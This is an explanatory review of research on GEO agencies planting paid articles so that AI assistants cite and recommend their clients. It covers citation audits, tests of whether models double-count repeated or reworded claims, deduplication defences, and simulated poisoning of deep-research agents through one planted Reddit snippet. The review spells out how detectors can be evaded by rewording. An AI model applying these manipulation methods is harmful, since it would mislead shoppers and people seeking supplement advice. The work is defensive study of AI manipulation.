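The number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the Apollo-9 broadcast in March 2026, but the placements' titles changed. The share of placements with a ranking word in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles that posed or answered a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Of 135 accounts with at least 20 placements both before and after the broadcast, 81 reduced their share of ranking titles, though the median account changed little.

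The bike campaign kept publishing rankings until September, then dropped them within days. That month, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many posed as corrections, warning readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading before presenting the client's "real" standing. The switch coincided with a bulletin in which China's internet regulator listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. The researchers had no evidence that one caused the other, and the client may have just ordered something different.

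Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, a newspaper investigation published in June 2026, found that the wider trade had never gone away and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Vendors had also changed their vocabulary, and those that used to offer to influence models' answers now offered "source management". A detector that judges single pages by their wording would have had to keep up with such changes, but an agency would find it harder to give up the shared timing and copied titles.

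### What nine assistants cited

GEOProbe put two sets of questions to assistants in October 2026. The first, a pilot to trace citations, put ten questions to nine assistants, usually three times each, and collected 254 answers. The second, called the "census", collected 334 answers from eight assistants to measure how often they named 14 clients with sustained campaigns. Each census question asked for recommendations in a client's product category, and the researchers also counted mentions of a leading brand from outside the network.

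They traced each cited page at three levels. The strict level included only pages written by a network account. The extended level added likely copies, which were pages whose title matched a network article for the same client or whose byline named a network account. The broad level added any page that named the client. Of 1,580 cited pages, 4.5% qualified at the strict level, 7.2% at the extended level and 20% at the broad level.

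| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming client | Answers naming leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
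| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The 20% figure includes honest coverage, such as an independent magazine's review of the client's bikes. Tang and colleagues treat the strict figure as a lower bound because their search missed some accounts. It is a lower bound only if the accounts they included belong to the network, and the validation sample is too small to guarantee that. Removing genuine news outlets and false byline matches lowers the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

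The paper's statement that every assistant cites pages attributable to the network is true of ChatGPT only at the broad level. None of the pages ChatGPT cited could be tied to a network account or a copy. The researchers tested ChatGPT through GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were old models by October 2026, so the result may not describe the ChatGPT that people were using then. They could not test Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

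Wenxin's high share probably has more to do with Baidu than with the network's skill. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found that 20% of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, which none of the other nine assistants they tested cited. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found that Baijiahao was also among the sites referenced most often in the AI summaries on Baidu's search page. An agency that publishes on Baijiahao is therefore using a platform that Baidu's assistant already cites heavily. Even so, assistants cited only 17 of the 453 Bilibili and Baijiahao accounts that had written for the pilot's clients, and 13 of those 17 were on Baijiahao.

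### How often the answers named the clients

In the census, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the category leader. The 334 answers came from only 14 questions, so this gap is less certain than it would be if each answer were a separate observation. Once the analysis allows for that, the true difference could plausibly range from 37 points in the leader's favour to 7 points in the client's.

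The average also combines categories with very different results. In five, including exam preparation, 79% to 100% of answers named the client, while in four others, including cat food and air conditioners, no more than 17% did. The researchers could not explain the difference.

An independent record can limit the effect of placed articles. When asked whether a stock-advisory client of the network was reliable, the assistants mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although the network had published articles defending it. GEO vendors, the network's own trade, fared better. When asked to recommend one, the assistants named at least one vendor that advertises through the network in 21 of 25 answers.

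### Would the clients have been named anyway?

The 68% for category leaders is a useful comparison, but measuring the placements' effect would require knowing how often the same clients would have been named if the network had never written about them. Some clients have genuine coverage, and a company that can pay for months of articles may also pay for advertising. The questions also imitated the placements' titles, which gave the network's pages a better chance of being retrieved than a shopper's own wording might.

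Models can also name a brand from memory. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 Italian shopping questions to three AI systems with web search on and off, and collected 19,200 answers. A brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without search and almost the same, 0.89 more, with it. In the UCLA study, ChatGPT named clients in 43% of census answers, although none of its pilot citations led to a network account or a copy. The census and the pilot used different questions, but the result fits the idea that many clients didn't need the network's pages to be named.

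In Tang and colleagues' pilot, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This gap is consistent with cited pages putting brands into answers, but it could also arise if the model searched for and cited pages about a brand it would have recommended anyway. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found that ChatGPT included a brand in its own search queries in 67% of cases when it would have recommended the brand without searching, and in 11% otherwise. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GPT's answers mentioned a brand 49% of the time when they cited its website but no search had named it, and 2.8% of the time when neither had happened. The paper calls these ratios descriptive, not causal.

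Memory is a weaker explanation for why ChatGPT names obscure brands. Chen and Koudas compared large US internet providers with small vendors of business software. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named a company, the odds that it also named the company were 4.2 times as high for large providers and 39.7 times as high for small vendors. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if paid articles matter most for companies the model has little information about.

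Clients with more placements also didn't appear more often in assistants' answers, either in the census or in a separate test of 40 clients. This counts against vendors' promises, but it doesn't show that the articles have no effect. Brands that assistants ignore may buy the most articles, which would hide a real benefit.

The number of pages published may also matter less than the number retrieved. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work at a commercial GEO research firm, examined brands that appeared in the pages Chinese assistants cited. The assistants named 2.1% of the brands found in only one cited page and 59.9% of those found in eleven or more. Popular brands also appear on more pages, which could explain some of the difference. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how often a brand appeared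 in their data, but that is an imperfect measure of popularity.

### A design that would isolate the effect

According to Beijing Youth Daily, GEO vendors test a campaign by asking an assistant the same question before and after it. If the client is missing from the first answer and appears in the second, the vendors count the campaign as a success. But the client may have appeared because the assistant's model changed in the meantime, or because the client launched a television campaign.

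Liu and colleagues removed most of that doubt by writing about things that did not exist. They invented a concept, checked that ten assistants and the web had no information about it, published articles containing distinctive made-up details, and asked the assistants about it daily. Eight of the ten cited the articles within a week. After an assistant's first citation, 62.9% of its answers cited the articles and 32.2% repeated a planted detail. For an invented product, the figures were 36.4% and 4.7%, and seven assistants did not cite the articles that week. Publishing can therefore cause citations, but answers that cited an article about the product rarely repeated its details.

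Like the Apollo-9 test, this study leaves open what placements do for real products. A better experiment would recruit, say, 60 little-known brands and measure how often assistants name each of them. It would then choose 30 at random to receive placements and ask the same questions again. If mentions of those 30 rose from 10% to 30% of answers, and mentions of the others from 10% to 14%, the placements would have added 16 points:

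$$(30 - 10) - (14 - 10) = 16$$

Repeating the questions with search switched off would help separate what a model retrieves from what it learned in training, though its training data might include older placements. The experiment would mislead real shoppers if it promoted real companies, which is a good reason to write about fictitious ones.

Researchers could avoid that with a replay, in which they save the pages an assistant retrieved, replace the network's articles with the next pages in the ranking, and have the model answer again. They could also change only the brand name. When Monaco and colleagues put invented brand and product names on otherwise identical product pages, the pages fell by an average of 0.44 places in a ranking of five. Such tests isolate what the model does with a page, but they don't measure the agency's success in getting it retrieved.

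Baidu could create a natural experiment by deleting the network's Baijiahao accounts. If the articles influence chatbots, the clients should then appear less often in Wenxin's answers, while DeepSeek's answers, which cited no Baijiahao pages in the pilot, should change little. The comparison would have to run for a while, because when Liu and colleagues deleted their own articles, Doubao was still citing them four days later, when the test ended.

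## Whether models count repeated statements as independent evidence

Ten retrieved pages that praise Ostrelle could come from ten customers or from one agency. A careful reader would draw very different conclusions in the two cases, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Let $G$ mean that the spray is good, $B$ that it is bad, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ the reviews:

$$\frac{P(G \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(B \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_i \mid G, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})}{P(r_i \mid B, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})}$$

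The reader starts with some odds that the spray is good. For each review, the reader multiplies the current odds by how likely that review was if the spray is good, divided by how likely it was if the spray is bad. Both likelihoods take the earlier reviews into account.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a spray is good, and a favourable review is twice as likely if it is good as if it isn't. If ten customers write favourable reviews independently, each review doubles the odds, bringing them to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, so the reader should be 99.9% sure that the spray is good. If nine of the reviews are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the spray worked, so they don't change the odds. The odds stay at 2 to 1 after the first review, and the reader should be 67% sure.

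Odds of 2 to 1 in Ostrelle's favor are still too high, because the agency would have written the first post for a bad spray too. A reader who knew where the posts came from would stay at even odds.

Real reviews often fall between these extremes. Ten customers may all have tried the spray, but only after reading the same glowing blog post. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors: if the errors have correlation $\rho$, $k$ estimates are worth $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 300 are still worth slightly less than two.

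### Evidence roots

An evidence root is the original observation or source from which a document takes a claim. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) define roots separately for each claim, because two documents can share a root for one claim but not for another. For example, two articles might quote the same allergy test to show that Ostrelle is gentle, while each writer separately timed how long a bottle lasts. The articles would share one root for the claim about gentleness but have two separate roots for how long a bottle lasts.

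Readers would ideally count roots instead of pages, but the text doesn't always reveal the number of roots. Ten customers could write ten short posts about Ostrelle, or an agency could write exactly the same ten posts. A program that sees only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that always recovers the roots from text exists only if no two possible cases have the same text but different roots.

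This rules out a perfect method, but imperfect ones can still be useful. Copied passages make a common source more likely, and so do facts from outside the text, such as the posting times that exposed the network on Bilibili.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported that people also failed to distinguish a true consensus from a false one, in which several reports rest on the same source. Economists study a similar error, which they call "correlation neglect". Shao and colleagues cite both lines of work as background to a common remedy for language models, which is to instruct them to count each source once.

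### One user, posted twice

A model that gives the answer found on three pages over the answer found on one might have a majority bias, which favours the answer with more sources, or a repetition bias, which favours text that appears more often, even if it all comes from one source. Most experiments don't distinguish between these biases, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests them separately.

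The experiment used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other subjects. The two tables in a pair disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth. Thirteen open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to choose between the two values. Because everything was fictional, the models could not use what they had learned in training.

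The researchers recorded the probability of choosing table A when neither table had a named source, and again when both did. The difference is the source preference:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

For example, suppose the probability of A rises from 50% to 60% when A's source is named as a government agency and B's as a social media user. The preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

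Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the preference moved.

| Support for the social media side | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the repeated text. Showing one user's table twice made every model favour social media over the government, and attributing the second copy to a different user added only about 4 points. When two users agreed but the prompt gave their table only once, the models still favoured the government. A spammer who pastes one report twice would therefore influence these models much more than an editor who condenses two reports into one.

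The experiment only tested how models choose between two answers without reasoning first. The researchers measured the probability the models gave each answer instead of having them write a response. In a separate test they added a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement. That test didn't include repeated tables, so it doesn't show whether repetition would make models answer when they would otherwise abstain.

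### The same words in one record or four

Liu and colleagues gave a model the same 160 words supporting one side of a question, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prewritten answers, one for each side.

Splitting the text of a single document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Retrieval systems routinely cut pages into passages, so one long advertisement cut into four passages might have roughly the influence of four short reviews.

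Part of this effect probably came from formatting, since four records need more headers and labels than one. In a stricter version of the test, both prompts had six slots, identical labels and the same length, and only the placement of the words differed. The effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points. It was still positive in all 16 comparisons, although four were too uncertain to rule out zero.

The researchers also built a small version of a keyword saturation attack, with 48 pairs of fictional products. For each product, they wrote a campaign brief containing three facts and restated it in four records of different genres, so all four had one root. For comparison, they wrote four records with separate roots: a laboratory test, a user panel, an endurance test and service data. They again compared four filled slots with one.

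| Model | Gain from splitting one campaign's text | Gain from splitting text with four roots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

A reader who tracked where evidence came from would give the campaign no extra credit for arriving in four pieces. Three of the models gave it 10 to 27 extra points, and they gave independent evidence less for arriving the same way. Mistral-7B did the opposite on both counts. The two columns use different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that these models generally reward independence.

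The averages also hide a large effect of order. For Qwen3-8B, splitting the independent evidence raised its influence by 41 points when the records came in one order and lowered it by 50 points when they came in reverse. These effects nearly cancel in the average, leaving the −4.3 in the table. An agency's campaign could therefore help or hurt depending on how the search system ordered the results.

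All four models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Copies influenced the answers models wrote themselves as well as the scores for prewritten answers. In another test, three models wrote a yes or no followed by a sentence, and showing one record four times shifted their yes-or-no answers by 16 to 21 points.

### When repetition helps and when it doesn't

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about paraphrases, which are what an agency would normally use instead of exact copies.

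*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each. Four models first answered from memory. Naphade then showed them up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer on 70% to 77% of questions, depending on the model, while separate documents changed it on 63% to 68%.

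Repetition appears clearly more effective by that measure, but in the same experiment, the answers that changed took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 separate documents. Each average includes only the questions on which that kind of evidence worked, so the two cover different questions. Paraphrases may have a higher average because they changed some harder-to-change answers that separate documents did not.

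Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found almost no benefit from repetition. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved pages. They asked four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, about fictional events and gave them up to five documents, each with enough information to answer correctly. With one document, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of 1,900 questions correctly. With five exact copies or five paraphrases it answered 72% correctly, but with five documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, it answered 88% correctly.

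These results are compatible because the tasks differ, and repetition matters most when the repeated claim conflicts with another answer. In the study by Ross and colleagues, no document offered a rival answer. The model only had to find the answer, and if it missed the answer in one document, a copy of that document was unlikely to help. Naphade's documents contradicted an answer the model had already given, and Schuster and colleagues' tables contradicted each other.

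The two Apollo-9 tests differed in the same way. When a question names an obscure product, the planted pages may have no competition, so repeating them should add little. Repetition could change the answer when a shopper asks for the best spray, because the planted pages then compete with others. None of these experiments measured whether extra posts also make retrieval more likely.

Ross and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems choose diverse documents. This is sensible for finding facts, but it could backfire when fake accounts supply the documents. Their "diverse" documents all described the same fictional events in different genres, and a single agency can easily produce that kind of diversity by turning one brief into a blog post, a press release and a forum thread.

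### How repetition can wear down a model's first answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a partial explanation of why a repeated claim can overcome a model's earlier view. In more than ten million trials, they gave 12 models a proposed answer to a problem and compared the results with what the models answered unaided. The odds of the proposed answer against an alternative roughly followed this rule:

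$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{w} \times e^{\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the effect of the proposal, and $w$ is the weight the model gives to its earlier odds. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models partly discarded their earlier odds whenever somebody proposed an answer.

A made-up example shows how this could favour a spammer. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 16 in favour of Ostrelle, $w$ is 0.5, and each post multiplies the odds by 4. After the first post, the model takes the square root of the old odds, 1 to 4, and multiplies it by 4, giving even odds. If the rule applies afresh to each copy, the second post raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the third to 8 to 1. Further copies raise them by smaller and smaller factors, towards a limit of 16 to 1. A reader who used Bayes' rule and recognised the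 copies would stop at 1 to 4.

Kawada and Kellis found that successive messages moved models by less than the sum of their separate effects. But they did not test product reviews, and the weight a model gave the messages varied with the subject and with how the prompt presented the proposal.

The researchers also found that being able to spot a bad answer gave models little protection against adopting it. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as a proposal. A chatbot may therefore repeat astroturfed claims even if it can explain what astroturfing is.

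### Copies, rewordings and a note about their origin

Three studies from October and November 2026 tested larger or newer models and varied what the prompt revealed about where the reports came from. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed four models one or more news reports stating each claim, and asked whether it was true. The table gives the share of claims the models accepted.

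| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

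The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets and accepted nothing when one outlet printed the same report three times. Phi4 responded to both repeated copies and the variety of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost anything it read once, so an attacker would have little need to repeat a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most discerning, since it did not accept claims significantly more often after three copies of a report than after one. But it accepted all 80 claims when three outlets worded them differently, and rewording takes an agency almost no effort.

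More copies did not always make models more likely to accept a claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length can't explain the drop for phi4, because padding three copies with unrelated reports made no real difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 also accepted fewer claims when three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when they were attributed to unknown outlets, perhaps because rival news organizations rarely publish identical text.

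The effect persisted when Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure" instead of only true or false. It accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded versions.

The note about a shared source lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero. It should have lowered it only to about 64%, because three copies of one report are no stronger evidence than the report itself. The model also rejected true claims about invented people when they carried the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

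### Current models when the origins are known

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on short scenarios that state who observed something and who merely passed it on. Repetition lost most of its effect in this setting. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report shifted the model's choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation shifted them by 6. Replacing that shared observation with a separate one shifted them by 59 points. The same replacement shifted choices by 75 points with GPT-5.4 and 42 with GPT-6 Sol.

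GPT-6 Sol did much worse in another part of the study, which also varied each source's track record and the quality of its evidence. Whether sources were independent changed its choices by less than 1 point, compared with 70 for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7. Whether a model takes independence into account can therefore depend on the layout, so a single score for how well it discounts copies would be misleading.

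A model can also identify relevant information without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable of two sources 99.5% of the time, but swapping their track records had no effect on which one it sided with.

Shao and colleagues set a harder and more precise test in November 2026. In each problem, two sources each gave three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact. A single report was right 65% of the time. They varied how closely the three reports from one source depended on each other, from independent errors to perfect agreement. The prompt gave all the probabilities and labelled the source of every report, so Bayes' rule gave an exact answer to each problem.

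Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave them weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability from the prompt.

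The study can't separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of its reasoning time, because Opus and Sol ran with reasoning at a low setting while Haiku and Luna ran with none. Nearly all the evidence for a strong repetition bias comes from small models or from prompts that leave no room for reasoning. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a point, but larger shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

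When Shao and colleagues withheld the exact probabilities and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Nobody could calculate the exact answer from these prompts, so the misses aren't necessarily errors. But they show that the near-perfect scores depended on information that a web search doesn't supply, such as the correlation between ten skincare reviews or the name of the agency that wrote them.

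The best recent models can evidently treat pages with a common origin as one piece of evidence, but it is hard to find out which pages those are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of all 80 reworded claims is an example of what can happen when a capable model doesn't know. Nobody has run the equivalent test on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol with reworded reports of unstated origin. None of these studies tested what models say when asked how many people hold an opinion, so they are evidence about how models choose between claims, not about how they describe a consensus.

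### Instructions and retraining

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to tell the model to assess the sources behind each option and not let repetition influence its choice. This reduced the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference for governments over social media.

An instruction can also make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This works for perfect copies, and it improved Haiku's answers on them. But when three reports from one source contained independent information, following the instruction meant ignoring two of them. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. A milder note, which explained that copies add nothing but that different original reports may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four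 models. However, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction when the reports were copies.

Retraining gave a stronger result in one small model. Schuster and colleagues made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, called the student, and trained it to match the original model, called the teacher. The student minimised this sum:

$$0.2\,D\big(T(\text{once}),\,S(\text{once})\big) + 0.8\,D\big(T(\text{once}),\,S(\text{repeated})\big)$$

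$T$ and $S$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt that repeats a table as the teacher would if the table appeared only once.

The method, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source was set against an unnamed one. The student model kept 72.5% of the teacher model's original preference for the government source. The method also worked on types of sources that the training had not included.

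But the training used exact copies of tables, which are much easier to recognise than 300 differently worded posts. It also included only repetition that the model should ignore, so a model trained this way might learn to disregard a second customer who agrees with the first. The researchers did not test the model on independent reports in different words.

### Grouping the pages before the model reads them

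Another approach is to filter out copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues group similar reports into chains and show the model only the earliest report in each. In a simulated news stream where each false claim had an original report and ten copies, this reduced the share of false claims that four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by at most about 4 points.

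Merely counting chains, without asking a model to judge the claim, worked badly. Their detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, which sounds good enough for a rule that accepts any claim with two separate chains behind it. But the attacker needs only one of the ten copies to slip through and pass as a second source, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} = 57\%$$

In the simulation, 57% of the copied falsehoods got through, as the formula predicts. If the detector's misses were independent, a falsehood with 300 copies would have a practically 100% chance of getting through, so posting more copies would help an attacker get past a rule meant to stop flooding.

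When Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 articles, the same detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Rewrites usually keep the names, dates and numbers, so the researchers added a second test that flags a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports of the same event.

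The test caught fewer copies, 74%, when the rewriter invented a few extra details. It recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists tend to add facts of their own. Short product reviews could be harder still, because a review such as "Calmed my rash, would buy again" contains no names or numbers to compare. The test automatically flags any report without such details as a copy.

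The researchers then inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and ran both detectors on them. Without the detectors, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With them, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by copies, 14% when they were spread by rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites added invented details. Neither detector helps against two sources that agree on a lie and write separate stories about it, because there is no copying to detect.

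Showing only one report per chain can also discard useful facts, since a later article may include something the first one left out. Liu and colleagues propose keeping all the distinct content in a group while limiting the group's total influence. Their method removes exact duplicates, then combines each group's remaining passages into a single record for the model. The limit on influence is a mathematical property of the representation, but the models they tested did not always behave accordingly. The limit also depends entirely on someone supplying the right groups.

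Grouping posts incorrectly can cause a system to undercount real opinions. If it treats every post containing "best for sensitive skin" as part of one campaign, it will count 300 customers who independently liked the spray and borrowed its slogan as one source. Independent sources lost 9 to 32 points when Liu and colleagues merged them, which gives an idea of how large the effect of such a mistake could be.

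## Simulated attacks on search and research agents

In most experiments on repetition, researchers gave a model the pages and asked it for an answer. A chatbot that does its own searching may never retrieve the planted pages, or may read them and then look for better sources. To study this, researchers build private copies of the search process, where they can insert false pages without real shoppers seeing them.

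### Why researchers leave the real web alone

In a typical simulation, an agent (a language model that can run searches and open pages by itself) sends a search query, and a program changes a few of the real results before the agent sees them. The program might add a sentence to a forum thread or swap in a page about a product that doesn't exist.

Researchers simulate these attacks mainly for ethical reasons. Once a search engine has indexed a page that praises a fake medicine, real patients can find it, and archives may keep copies after the researchers delete it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ruled out live posting for this reason, so they couldn't attack commercial research agents, whose searches run on the companies' own servers. Private tests also make causes easier to establish, because researchers can run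 the same question with and without the planted text.

A drawback of these simulations is that researchers often choose how frequently the planted text appears. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, always put a planted page fifth among the first ten results. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, assumed that the attacker's text was already on the results page. If planted pages appear for only one shopper in a hundred, an attack with a 70% success rate in such a study would succeed on only 0.7% of all shoppers.

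Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring the whole process. They added text only to pages that already existed, and the agent received it only if its own searches returned those pages. But their study can't show whether a moderator would have deleted the text before the agent found it, or how long the text would have taken to appear in Google's results.

### One sentence on a popular page

The Cornell Tech team's study, released in May 2026 and later revised, tested deep-research agents, which run many searches for each question and write a report with citations. The team tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using Google results and GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, to write the reports. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including brunch restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription. They chose topics where people value forum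 advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

The agents retrieved the same pages repeatedly, even though they write their own search queries, which vary from run to run. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and more than half of it was from Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product comparisons. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 of these recurring pages in common, so a single comment on one of them could influence the reports of both systems.

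The researchers then simulated adding about 13 words praising a fictional business or product to one frequently retrieved page. They put the words in the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link. The agents usually get only the snippet of a Reddit page because Reddit blocks them from fetching the full page.

Success had two parts. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the altered text reached the agent, and the mention rate is the share in which the report named the fictional product. No report named it without exposure, so:

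$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

For Co-STORM, this gives $0.606 \times 0.506 \approx 0.307$. If 1,000 people asked such questions, the altered text would reach the agent for 606 of them, and about 307 would get a report that named the fictional product.

The team repeated the test with three altered pages, and again with alterations to every page the agent retrieved from one forum or section of a site.

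| System | Text altered on | Exposure | Mention after exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | A whole forum | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | A whole forum | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
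| | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| | A whole forum | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

One sentence on one page produced most of the effect here, although a keyword saturation attack is supposed to work through volume. Altering a whole forum raised the overall mention rate by 10 to 14 points in two systems and slightly lowered it in the third. Of Ostrelle's 300 posts, the few that land on pages agents already read might account for most of the campaign's influence. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and a detector that looks only for large numbers of posts would miss a single well-placed comment.

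Extra pages add less than one might expect because their appearances overlap. If Co-STORM had retrieved three pages independently, each in 60.6% of runs, at least one would have appeared in 94% of runs:

$$1 - (1 - 0.606)^3 \approx 0.94$$

The actual figure was 66.1%. The second and third pages were less popular than the first, which explains some of the gap. The rest is probably because a search that returns one thread about cancelling Comcast tends to return the others too.

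The attack also worked when the researchers supplied full Reddit threads instead of short snippets. They added about 130 words to the end of three threads, and the planted text made up at most 4% of everything retrieved. Reports written after exposure to this text still named the fictional product 30% to 53% of the time.

### Brunch, cryptocurrency and supplements

The results varied as much by topic as by system. After exposure, Co-STORM named the fictional brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but the fictional cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The researchers guess that language models are less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency than something like a fictional roadside-assistance service, which fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to the American motoring club AAA. The percentages for individual topics are rough because each topic had an average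 of only 16 questions.

Two of the topics, supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, had almost no exposure because the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written pages for different questions. After moderators of supplement forums reported covert promotion, the team ran a larger test with 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about compounds with little good evidence behind them. They simulated comments promoting a compound that doesn't exist. These comments reached Co-STORM in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) named the compound. That rate is low compared with the one for brunch questions, but taking an untested supplement is more dangerous than having a bad brunch.

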